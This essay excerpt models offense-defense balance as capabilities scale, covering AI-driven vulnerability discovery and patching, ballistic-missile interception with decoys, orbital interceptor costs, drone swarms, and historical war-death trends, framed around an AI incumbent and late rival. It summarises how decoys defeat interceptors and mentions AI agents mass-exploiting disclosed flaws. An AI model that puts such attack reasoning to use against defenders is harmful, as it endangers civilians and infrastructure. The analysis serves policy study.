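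The zero-day model can accommodate slow repair with a small change. Suppose the defender repairs only a share q of the flaws it finds in time. Until the search is complete, the attacker can then expect

E[S] = A × (1 − qD/N)

With ten flaws, equal effort and a defender that repairs 40% of the flaws it finds (q = 0.4), the attacker has 4 usable flaws at effort 5 and 6 at effort 10. If the defender repaired everything it found, the attacker would have 2.5 and none. The attacker's total never falls as effort increases if the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, because the attacker's new discoveries then always outnumber the flaws it loses to repairs. According to public figures, the repair rate for open-source software as a whole is far below half.

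An incumbent might do much better. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, which it could do without waiting for anyone else. A rich incumbent that controls its own software and has AI to write and test repairs would be in a similar position, though it would still be exposed to flaws in anything it depends on but doesn't control.

### Organizations that patch late

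A fix protects a system only after someone installs it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides organizations into leading-edge ones, which invest heavily in security, and trailing-edge ones, which run old software and have few security staff. It cites a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

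This neglect may have been fairly sensible while skilled attackers were scarce, but AI makes such targets worth attacking. It also shortens the time between the release of a fix and the first attack on those who haven't installed it. The paper criticizes Garfinkel and Dafoe's result for assuming that defenders bear the cost of a breach and can respond in time. For organizations that do neither, the curve's eventual downturn matters little.

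Published fixes can even make late patchers worse off, since a fix helps attackers work out what was wrong. In the ten-flaw example with q = 0.4, if the defender finds and publishes five flaws, three of them remain open, and an attacker can use them without having searched for flaws itself. A late rival could get much of its arsenal this way.

The paper predicts a surge in attacks but doesn't measure one, and the evidence since then is mixed. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported campaign in which hundreds of AI agents attacked recently disclosed flaws in one company's software. The agents first succeeded in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. But VulnCheck knew of only two cases in which attackers had exploited any of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

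Attackers can also get in without a software flaw, such as by tricking an employee. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine standard arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and concludes that AI would push different arguments in different directions. The zero-day model covers only one part of the field, but progress is easiest to count there.

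### When new code keeps bringing new flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automation to favor defense decisively if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the case where new flaws keep appearing. New code adds hidden flaws, searching moves them onto a list of known flaws, and a repair team with limited capacity works through the list.

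If 10 new flaws arrive each week and the defender finds 5 percent of the undiscovered flaws each week, the number still undiscovered settles at 200. A tool that searches twice as fast reduces that number to 100. Discoveries jump at first, then fall back to 10 a week. Faster searching therefore leaves fewer undiscovered flaws, but some always remain. The Firefox figures would fit this pattern, with April as the jump, although a few months of data can't confirm it.

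The list of known flaws keeps growing whenever valid findings arrive faster than the team can repair them. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems and found that compromises spread further as discovery sped up. This result is largely built in, because only known, unrepaired flaws cause harm in the simulation. Undiscovered flaws are harmless, so finding them faster can hardly help. The comparison of remedies is more useful. With discovery eight times faster, in a network with a few highly connected hubs, doubling repair capacity did better on all four reported measures than weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent. (The paper's abstract suggests that the second remedy can work better in such networks.)

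Cosandal and colleagues focus on speed. In their main model, attackers gather around each unrepaired flaw. Each attacker attracts others and leaves after exploiting the flaw. The defender discovers flaws at one rate and repairs them in order of discovery at another. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and its spare repair rate, which is the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

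In a numerical example by Cosandal and colleagues, attackers multiply at a rate of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for spare repair capacity, and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. They then suppose that AI doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, along with the defender's discovery and repair rates. The attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, which exceeds the new discovery rate of 0.50, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. They conclude that equal improvement on both sides does not necessarily preserve security.

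The result depends heavily on which rates AI is assumed not to change. In the example, attackers finish and leave at the same pace as before. If AI doubled that pace too, the same formula would give an attacker growth rate of 0.30 and about 7 exploits per flaw, which is much better for the defender than 34. If new flaws also arrived twice as fast, the answer would be 34 again, because doubling every rate makes the same events happen in half the time.

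Very long repair delays may be much more common than the model allows, since *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) describes real repair times as heavy-tailed. With such delays, any steady growth in attackers makes the average infinite. This happens because the model lets attackers multiply forever. The average is finite in a second version of the model, where attackers' interest in a flaw fades.

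Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when a defender can find and repair every flaw. They focus on AI systems, where a flaw is an input that gets past the safeguards, but the mathematics is general. They assume that every remaining flaw has some minimum chance of discovery in each round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. Under these assumptions, the defender eventually repairs every flaw in a fixed, finite set. With 10,000 flaws and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, the defender has at least a 99 percent chance of having repaired them all after 1,382 rounds. If the set grows without limit, the defender still eventually repairs each flaw, but there may never be a time when none remain.

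Repairing whole families of flaws at once is much faster than repairing flaws one by one. Suppose each round tests one of 1,000 flaws at random. Repairing them all individually takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the flaws fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a whole family, it takes about 29. Mozilla made this kind of repair in Firefox after outside researchers had escaped one of the browser's protective layers several times by similar means. It changed the design to block the whole approach, and later saw in its logs that Mythos had tried that approach many times and failed.

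Majumdar and Chavan also model when an attacker would stop searching. This happens once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches vr/c, where v is the value to the attacker of each unit of time inside the system, r is how productive its searching is and c is the cost of searching. If AI doubles r and both of the defender's rates, the defender's product quadruples while vr/c only doubles, so equal improvement favors the defender. If AI also halves the cost of searching, vr/c quadruples too and neither side gains. But v depends on who is attacking. A criminal gang values access for the money it brings in. A late rival whose survival might depend on being able to threaten the incumbent would presumably value access far more, and so would keep searching against defenses that would make the gang stop.

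## Missiles, drones and interceptors: where more of everything may favor attack

An interceptor can stop only one missile, so each additional missile requires another interceptor. By contrast, a repaired software flaw stays repaired, so a defender can in principle fix every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably undergoes only offensive scaling, with no later stage in which growth helps the defender.

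### One interceptor for each missile

Their example is a warship that defends itself entirely with surface-to-air missiles. The formula comes from a simple model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. The attacker fires A missiles. The defender fires D interceptors and divides them evenly, so each missile faces D/A of them. An interceptor destroys its intended missile with probability P and has no chance of hitting any other. It therefore misses with probability 1 − P, and if the misses are independent, all the interceptors aimed at one missile miss with probability (1 − P)^(D/A). A missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. Multiplying by the number of missiles gives the expected number of hits:

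E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is 0.8, every surviving missile hits (Q = 1), and the defender has one interceptor per missile. Then 10 missiles give 2 hits, 100 give 20, and 1,000 give 200. With r interceptors per missile, success-from-a-ratio is Q × (D/r) × (1 − P)^r, which grows in direct proportion to D. (Garfinkel and Dafoe's printed version leaves out the division by r, which makes no difference when the two sides have equal numbers.)

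Ratio-for-success also rises, but much more slowly. To expect two hits, the attacker needs 10 missiles against 10 interceptors, 50 against 100, 250 against 750, and 1,250 against 5,000. The ratio rises from 1 to 4 interceptors per missile as the defender's stock grows 500-fold. It would not get near 1,000 at any realistic stock size, so offensive scaling between equals does little to help a very small rival.

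Missile defense meets three of the four conditions for OD-scaling. An intercepted missile does no harm, any hit counts toward the attacker's success, and interceptors sometimes miss, which leaves gaps to exploit. The fourth condition, defensive saturation, is doubtful because interceptors packed into a wall around a ship would get in each other's way, and a ship can store and launch only a limited number. An interceptor rocket also can't stay in position until the attacker arrives, as a soldier at a post can.

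### The number of hits and the share that get through

In all three cases above, 20 percent of the missiles get through. Whether growth has helped the attacker depends on the target. A warship doesn't get tougher when both sides buy more missiles. If it takes ten hits to sink, it will almost certainly survive an attack by 10 missiles and almost certainly sink if attacked by 100.

But suppose the target is a country that has grown with the arsenals, from 10 factories to 1,000, and that each hit destroys a different factory. The country loses 2 of its 10 factories in the small war and 200 of its 1,000 in the large one, which is 20% in both cases. If it had grown faster than the arsenals, it would have lost a smaller share.

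The number of missiles matters more when a single hit is a disaster. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), by a panel of physicists and engineers, points out that one nuclear warhead over a major city could kill a million people, so a defense must be nearly perfect to give decisive protection. If each missile faces one interceptor with an 80 percent chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one missile gets through is 20 percent for one missile, 89 percent for ten, and almost 100 percent for a hundred.

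The defender can respond by firing more interceptors at each missile. With two each, 4 percent of the missiles get through, and with three each, 0.8 percent. This works only if the interceptors fail independently, which they don't if they share a design flaw.

### Interception rates and decoys

Interception rates from real attacks usually measure the performance of a whole defense rather than of each interceptor, so they aren't estimates of P. When Iran attacked Israeli air bases with medium-range ballistic missiles in 2024, Israeli and American defenses appear to have intercepted 60 to 80 percent of them, according to an analysis that the American Physical Society cites. If the defenders had fired two interceptors at every missile, an overall rate of 80 percent would mean each interceptor worked only about 55 percent of the time.

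These rates do not apply to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The missiles over Israel traveled about 1,000 km at around 3 km per second, while ICBM warheads travel 10,000 km or more at over 7 km per second. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over roughly seven decades, and that no American system has demonstrated that it can intercept even one long-range missile or warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Both helped lead the American Physical Society's study.

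The main problem for the defender is decoys. An ICBM's warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and because there is no air to slow light objects, a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as the heavy warhead. The attacker can make balloons that look like warheads, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. The attacker can also break up the rocket's last stage to produce misleading debris.

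Suppose that 10 warheads face 40 interceptors, close to the 44 that the United States has in its ground-based system against ICBMs, and that P is again 0.8. With four interceptors for each warhead, the defender can expect only 0.016 warheads to get through. Now suppose that each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defender can't tell apart from it. The defender then faces 100 objects and has interceptors for only 40. The expected number of warheads getting through rises to 6.8, and bringing it back to 0.016 would take 400 interceptors.

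If a defender fired up to four interceptors at a warhead one at a time, checking the result after each shot, it would use about 1.25 on average instead of four. But the American ground-based system has never been tested this way, and its sensors may not be able to confirm that an interceptor destroyed a warhead rather than a decoy. A single rocket can also carry several small interceptors, as the next American design will. This gives the defender more shots but doesn't help it identify the warhead.

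A rival that starts late can still use decoys, because they don't require advanced technology. In 1999, American intelligence agencies judged that new missile states would probably have simple countermeasures by the time they tested an ICBM. "Space-based interceptors make even less sense now" (*Defense One*, 2026) presents two MIT researchers' argument that decoys defeat interception in space wherever the interceptors are based.

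Below an altitude of about 100 km, the air slows light decoys and exposes the warhead. But less than a minute then remains before impact, so interceptors must be very close to what they protect. The defender therefore has to guard each city separately instead of defending a perimeter around them all.

### The price of stopping one more missile

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to stop one more missile, divided by what that missile costs the attacker. The American Physical Society estimates that an additional ICBM costs about $20 million. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) price the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched American interceptor, at $27 million to $30 million.

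The defender needs more than one interceptor per missile. Using the SM-3 price as a rough guide (its designers didn't intend it for ICBMs), three interceptors cost about $90 million, or 4.5 times as much as a $20 million missile. If the missile also releases nine convincing decoys, the defender needs 30 interceptors, which cost about 45 times as much as the missile. An incumbent with 1,000 times the rival's resources could afford either defense.

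Even a defender with money left would need to have enough interceptors ready, because a single attack can use up its stock. At three interceptors per incoming object, 44 interceptors cover 14 objects. Lamb and Grego cite estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs with several warheads each, and that one Russian submarine could launch about 100 warheads.

### Why interceptors in orbit must surround the planet

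Decoys are much less of a problem if the defender hits the missile during its boost phase, while the engines are still burning. The exhaust is bright, and the missile usually hasn't released its decoys yet. But this phase lasts only three to five minutes for current ICBMs, so the interceptor has to start nearby. Interceptors on drones off the coast couldn't get to many North Korean launch sites in time to hit a fast-burning missile, which is why there is interest in putting interceptors in orbit.

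A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth while the Earth turns beneath it, so it spends nearly all its time out of range of North Korea. The defender therefore needs enough satellites that one is always in range.

By a rough calculation, a defense would need about 500 satellites carrying interceptors to have an average of one in range of a Hwasong-18, a North Korean solid-fuel ICBM. The missile's engines probably burn for about 170 seconds. The American Physical Society assumes that the defense needs 45 seconds to detect the missile and work out where to aim, and must hit it within 165 seconds of launch. That leaves 120 seconds for the interceptor to reach it. At 4 km per second, an interceptor can travel 480 km in that time, so it covers a circle of about 720,000 square km. Orbits that reach 45 degrees north and south pass over about 360 million square km, or about 500 times that area.

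Stein and colleagues use a version of this calculation, as Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller did in 1990. The American Physical Society's model gives a higher number, at least 1,600, partly because its interceptors take time to reach full speed and partly because it requires an interceptor to be in range at every moment, rather than on average.

This is evidently the origin of a claim in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. The essay says, without giving a source, that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to "reliably destroy" one Hwasong-18. The number is right, but "reliably" is wrong, because 1,600 interceptors guarantee only that one is within reach of the missile, and the calculation assumes that it works perfectly and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. It also assumes that the system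 doesn't try to protect Alaska or the northern parts of the mainland, and that it fires almost automatically. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number to 3,600.

Carnegie Endowment (2003) reported that a 2003 American Physical Society study had already put the minimum at 1,600 for one solid-fuel North Korean missile, when defense officials were discussing 300 to 600 interceptors for a whole system. A technical supplement to the newer study, also from the American Physical Society (2025), shows that the newer study's model of the Hwasong-18 is based on a missile in the 2003 study, so the two figures aren't independent. The simpler method supports hundreds of satellites per missile, and more for a faster-burning missile, but not the exact figure of 1,600.

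A third estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for the US Congress. *CBO's Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) includes a constellation able to engage ten ICBMs at once. The estimates differ mostly because of the missile and the time allowed for a decision:

| Estimate | Missiles launched together | Decision time | Interceptors in orbit |
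| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Physical Society | 1 Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel, 289-second burn) | None | 400 |
| American Physical Society | 1 Hwasong-18 | None | 1,600 |
| American Physical Society | 1 Hwasong-18 | 30 seconds | 3,600 |
| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-18s | None | 16,000 |
| American Physical Society | 10 Hwasong-18s | 30 seconds | 36,000 |
| Stein and colleagues | About 4 hypothetical missiles with a 100-second burn | 30 seconds, including detection | Over 5,000 |
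| CBO | 10 ICBMs | Very little | 7,800 |

(CBO doesn't state its decision time. Stein and colleagues infer that it allows about 15 seconds from launch to firing.)

Older technology could hurt a rival if it had only slow-burning missiles, which are much easier to stop. But fast-burning missiles have existed since the Cold War. The Soviet Topol burned for about 186 seconds.

The table also shows why this kind of defense doesn't saturate. Ten missiles launched together from one area require ten times as many interceptors as one missile does, and most of the constellation is too far away to help when the attack comes. As with the thinly held front, the attacker chooses where to strike. If the launches are at least 200 seconds apart, new interceptors have time to move into position, but the attacker has no reason to space them out.

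The cost-exchange ratio heavily favors the attacker. The American Physical Society estimates that 5,500 interceptors to defend against ten Hwasong-15s would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. One more missile would cost the attacker $20 million, but the defender would need about 550 more interceptors, costing $10 billion to $18 billion. The defender would therefore spend 500 to 900 times as much, which the society rounds to 1,000. A ratio of 1,000 would cancel a defender's thousandfold lead in resources. The society says commercial methods might cut the defender's cost by a factor of ten or more, but doubts that they would be reliable enough.

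The attacker could also destroy the interceptors. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, which estimated that an undefended interceptor satellite would cost about 40 times as much as destroying it with small ground-launched weapons. They note that the anti-satellite weapons Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive. A cheaper tactic might be to launch unarmed rockets that look like ICBMs and let the defender waste its interceptors on them.

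### What a national shield would cost

The Trump administration's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, has made these questions practical. CBO estimates that a system matching the president's January 2025 order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *TWZ's 7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the space layer accounts for $743 billion, and that each satellite costs about $22 million and lasts around five years before drag brings it down. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years therefore takes about 30,000 satellites. Without the space layer, the total would fall to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026).

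The Pentagon's figure is $185 billion through 2035, according to *Bureaucracy Times*' "A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification" (2026). The two figures measure different things, because CBO priced the president's order when the Pentagon hadn't shared its plans. In August 2026, *Breaking Defense*'s "Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief" reported that the program office had repeatedly refused to brief CBO. The office did so on September 25, four days before CBO repeated its estimate to the Senate. The Pentagon may also be planning a smaller system than the president ordered. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has told Congress that boost-phase interceptors won't go into production if they aren't affordable.

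According to TWZ, CBO says that Russia or China could overwhelm even the larger system with the nuclear forces they already have. Lamb and Grego see no prospect of a successful defense against such a major attack for the foreseeable future.

A much richer incumbent might do better, but cheaper rockets alone wouldn't help it much. CBO already assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, below today's typical price, and launches make up less than 5 percent of the space layer's cost. Cheaper satellites would help more. But if automated factories built both satellites and missiles at a tenth of today's prices, the cost-exchange ratio would stay the same.

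### Could drones form the wall that missiles can't?

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought saturation more plausible for drones than for missiles. They imagined one swarm trying to get close enough to a target to damage it while another swarm tries to stop it. This resembles missile defense, except that drones are slower and can hover, coordinate closely and perhaps fight several attackers in turn, so a defending swarm might fill the air around a target and keep it filled.

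Suppose the defender wants a dome of drones 2 km from the target, with one drone for every 50-meter square (an invented spacing). The dome has an area of about 25 square km, so covering it takes about 10,000 drones. With only 100, the defender leaves 99 percent of it open. The dome stays the same size if the attacker doubles its swarm.

The dome holds only if each defending drone can beat the attacking drones that reach its square, and only a limited number can arrive there at once. If a defending drone is destroyed in stopping its first attacking drone, the attacker can open a hole by sending several drones at the same square. The defender must then replace its losses one for one, much as in the missile case. Garfinkel and Dafoe called OD-scaling for drone swarms "plausible but far from certain."

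Current interceptor drones have some of the abilities this would require. *CBO's Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes models that can loiter over a defended area and change targets after launch. But they work by flying into the hostile drone, so one is unlikely to stop many in a row. These models are evidence that defenders can keep drones waiting in the air, but much weaker evidence that those drones could hold a dome against a large swarm.

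The defender also has to see the attackers coming. Small drones fly low and slowly, and radar can mistake them for birds. CBO puts the detection range at about 6 miles for radar and about 2.5 miles for sensors that pick up the drones' radio signals. It concludes that no single system gives full protection.

Radio jamming comes closer to saturation in one respect, since a jammer doesn't use up an interceptor each time it stops a drone. But Russia and Ukraine both use some drones that have no radio link to jam, because they follow a programmed route or trail a thin fiber-optic cable back to the operator. Lasers don't use up interceptors either, but CBO says they may need to stay on a drone for tens of seconds. At 20 seconds each, a laser could stop three drones a minute, and a large swarm could arrive faster than that.

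Even if a dome worked, the defender would need one for every target. CBO estimates that a layered defense for one military base, 5 miles on each side, would cost about $74 million to install and $5 million a year to support. Installing it at 100 bases would cost $7.4 billion. The small drones in CBO's study cost less than $250,000 each, so an attacker could buy about 300 of them for the price of installing one base's defense. For a few small, valuable targets, such as aircraft hangars, the defender could use a mesh or rigid cover that costs less than $400,000, although a coordinated swarm might break through it. An incumbent with thousands of sites would have to choose which to protect, and the attacker could send its whole swarm to one of the others.

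## Whether history shows the balance shifting as capabilities grow

If growing capability tended to shift the balance a long way, centuries of improving weapons should have had a visible effect on the historical record. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, found little evidence of one. His main evidence is a chart of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate fluctuates from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes in that time.

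Tabarrok makes the same point about computers and biology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. One reader objected that governments reveal too little about their cyber operations for outsiders to judge. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in how often biological attacks happen or how much damage they do. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs a lot of evidence that it differs from earlier technologies.

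Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on law and AI, replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024). He agrees that the lack of a trend is interesting, but he doesn't think deaths in war measure the balance, and he thinks an attacker may need only a brief advantage.

### What the chart shows

The figures up to 2000 come from a catalog by the political scientist Peter Brecke. According to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), the catalog covers conflicts that killed at least 32 people in a year and is meant to include deaths from hunger and disease. Brecke calls it unfinished and says it could easily grow by 20 percent or more. The gaps are worst in the distant past and outside Europe, so the true death rate may have fallen over the centuries while the recorded one stayed level. Where Brecke found no death toll,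 Our World in Data enters 32. It also spreads each war's deaths evenly across its years, which understates the deaths in the worst years.

The chart has a logarithmic scale, so each step up the axis multiplies the death rate by ten. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives approximate rates of 2 deaths per 100,000 people in 2000 and about the same in 1400, compared with 90 in the First World War, 150 in the Thirty Years' War and 200 in the Second World War. The highest rate is a hundred times the lowest, but they are only two steps apart on the chart. On an ordinary scale, the quiet years would be almost at the bottom and the great wars far above them. A logarithmic scale doesn't hide a trend, though, so this objection weakens the impression of stability more than it weakens Tabarrok's claim about the long run.

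### Why deaths don't measure the balance

The number of deaths depends on how easy it is to attack, but also on how many wars start, what the two sides want and how long they fight. Strong defenses can raise the death toll by prolonging a war. O'Keefe gives the First World War as an example, and the war in Ukraine may be another. *UCDP* (2026), a summary of Uppsala University's latest conflict data, attributes at least 94,700 deaths in 2025 to that war, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths worldwide. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes it as conventional wisdom that defense dominates the modern battlefield.

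Uppsala's other figures show that the number of conflicts can be high while the death rate is low. It counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, eight of them between states, and both numbers are the highest since its records began in 1946. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people that year. In a world of about 8.2 billion, that is 3 per 100,000, near the bottom of Tabarrok's chart (though the two sources count deaths differently). Nearly a third of the dead were civilians killed in one-sided violence, much of it after a paramilitary group captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Those deaths provide little evidence about the balance between armed opponents, because the victims couldn't fight back.

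*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the spread of war sizes with a model that has no variable for weapons. Each year's deaths are the previous year's multiplied by a random factor, and a tenfold rise is about as likely as a tenfold fall. For wars between states, the model also needed more intense fighting. The factors come from real wars, so they may already include the effect of weapons, but the result suggests that escalation strongly influences the final death toll.

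Fear of retaliation also keeps deaths down. The writer Gwern, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, points out that the chart can't show weapons that governments could have built but didn't, such as the physicist Edward Teller's proposed "backyard bomb", a nuclear device so large that its owner would not need to deliver it. Biology may be similar. Attacks have been rare, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage there.

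Even the frequency of war may be a poor guide to the offense-defense balance. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compares European wars before and after the French Revolution. From 1648 to 1789, wars were frequent, bloody and long, with much attrition and few decisive battles, which he takes as signs that defense was strong. From 1815 to 1914, they were fewer and usually short and decisive, which suggests that offense was stronger. Fearon argues that offensive advantage makes the result of a war more extreme, so rulers have good reason to stay at peace when they might lose the capital rather than a border province.

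If Fearon is right, the balance shifted a great deal between the two periods, and deaths moved in the opposite direction from what most theorists would expect. *Offense-defense theory*, a statistical study of wars and lesser military disputes, also casts doubt on whether shifts in the balance have much effect on how often states fight. This is a problem for the theory, but also for Tabarrok, because if the balance has little effect on the number of wars, a steady number of wars is no evidence that the balance has been steady.

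O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. But better roads, writing and taxation also make large states possible, so territory isn't a clean measure of the offense-defense balance either.

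Because the balance depends on the actors and the objective, a global average can also mislead. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, calls the idea of a single balance the most important misconception about the subject. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs the attacker must spend three times as much as the defender, but in the tenth, which might be the incumbent and the late rival, the attacker needs only a fiftieth as much. The geometric mean, which the essay tries as an average, is still about 1.8 to 1 in the defender's favor.

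### Why harm can stay level while its cost rises

Tabarrok thinks the balance has stayed stable because attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that helps one activity more than the other may not change which side has the advantage. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen has nothing to defend. O'Keefe adds that an AI could attack people through weaknesses it doesn't share, for instance by making the air unbreathable. A late rival that wants to survive has something to defend. If the incumbent AI doesn't need air either, poisoning the air would work only as a threat to people the incumbent cares about.

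Tabarrok has since offered another explanation, from economics. When an attack gets cheaper, defenders look for the cheapest way to prevent the added damage rather than simply accepting it.

Suppose a country has a $10 billion site and a 1 percent chance of losing it to an attack each year, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. A cheap new drone raises the chance to 20 percent and the expected loss to $2 billion. If a defense costing $300 million a year brings the chance back to 1 percent, the country will buy it, since it would be worth up to $1.9 billion a year. The expected number of destroyed sites would then be the same as before the drone, but losses and protection together would cost $400 million a year, four times as much as before.

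Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold in total. He attributes the growth to the size of the economy and the share of it that is online, so it may not mean that each dollar of online business became harder to protect. Trager's model describes a similar possibility between states, in which peace can hold while the arms needed to deter an attack become a heavier burden.

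Soldiers have adapted even more successfully. In *Dispersion versus Lethality*, Christopher Lawrence describes data collected by the military historian Trevor Dupuy in which weapons became vastly more lethal over the centuries while the share of an army killed or wounded per day of battle fell. One reader of a chart of the data put daily losses at 20 to 30 percent in the Thirty Years' War and only 2 to 3 percent in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Troops spread out, fought at longer range and made better use of cover, which a city can't do, at least not quickly.

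### Time to adapt, and surviving the first attack

The equilibrium argument assumes that an affordable defense exists and that defenders will invest in it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns against taking this for granted in cybersecurity. The argument also assumes that defenders have time to adapt, and adapting has often taken decades. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army, found that 15 to 20 years typically passed between a weapon's invention and its adoption. Long-range rifles appeared in the 1850s, followed by machine guns and rapid-fire artillery, but according to the study, no army fully adapted its tactics to them until Germany did in 1918.

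Slow adoption also gave opponents time to respond. According to the study, the atomic bomb was the only invention that had changed the balance of power by itself; other weapons did so only after somebody worked out new tactics for them. An AI that could design a weapon, build it and plan its use within months would remove much of this delay. Defenders' delays might not shrink as fast, especially if people must approve each step. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, makes a similar argument about software. He thinks AI may eventually favor defenders but says it is currently increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity.

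The defender also has to survive until the new equilibrium arrives. If the defense in the drone example takes three years to build, the country has a 49 percent chance of losing the site in that time. If it has a hundred such sites, it can learn from the first loss and protect the rest, which it can't do if it has only one.

I think this is O'Keefe's strongest point. Many societies in history were conquered or wiped out, and their conquerors' later difficulties didn't help the societies they had defeated. Likewise, a late rival may need only a short period in which it could do unacceptable damage, provided the incumbent knows about it and can't wait for it to end.

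### Rare and very large attacks

A few enormous wars account for much of the death toll from war, so even a long record may be too short to reveal a change. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) examines 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Large wars (roughly the deadliest quarter) began about once every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

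The postwar peace could easily be due to chance. If the underlying risk of war had been constant since 1823, there would still be a 62 percent chance of a postwar period at least this peaceful. The pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be statistically significant. This gives some support to Tabarrok's view, since the number and size of wars fit a constant process despite enormous technological change. But the record is too short to rule out a moderate change in risk, including a rise.

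*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Those that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, so a few decades without one prove very little. Cirillo and Taleb also estimate that the true average size of major conflicts, adjusted for today's population, is about twice the average in the record, because the record probably doesn't include the worst wars that could happen.

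The record is even weaker evidence about attacks that have never happened. Suppose a new weapon creates a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills a tenth of humanity. This raises the expected annual death rate by 100 per 100,000 people, about fifty times the recorded rate in 2000. Yet there is a 61 percent chance that fifty years would pass without such an attack, in which case the chart would not show the added risk.

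O'Keefe does see a trend in the worst wars. Reading the chart by eye, he finds no conflict above 100 deaths per 100,000 people before 1600 and several afterward. A commenter suggested that wars haven't necessarily become more destructive for the countries that fight them. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the global death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. The distinction hardly matters for an incumbent that spans the planet, because one war could reach everything it has.

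### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Better evidence would track the cost of attack directly. Fearon proposes measuring how long wars between roughly equal opponents last and how decisive their battles are, which would work for conquest. For damage, one could estimate each year what an attacker must spend to do a fixed amount of harm to a defended target, and compare this with what defenders spend on protection. If Tabarrok is right, the attacker's cost should recover after each new weapon lowers it, without defenders spending a growing share of their income on protection. If that share keeps rising, the balance is shifting toward offense even though losses are level.

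The incumbent would also want to know how long the recovery takes. The 1964 study dates the adoption of new weapons, and dating the first effective defenses against them would show how long past defenders remained exposed. The data should also include failed attacks and narrow escapes, since a count of deaths doesn't distinguish a defender that survived by luck from one that was never in danger.

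## What the models say when one side is far weaker

Garfinkel and Dafoe mostly chart their formulas for equal sides, but the formulas can also be calculated for unequal sides. The calculations below apply them to a very small attacker and a very large defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not report these results, which are new calculations based on published models and make all the same simplifications.

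### A small force at a long front

When D defenders are spread evenly across N points, a small attacker does best by sending its whole force to one point, where it meets D/N defenders and loses B attackers for each one. No attackers get through if the defender's total force is at least N/B times the attacker's. With a breakthrough ratio (B) of 2, the defender needs 5 times the attacker's force to hold ten points and 500 times to hold 1,000.

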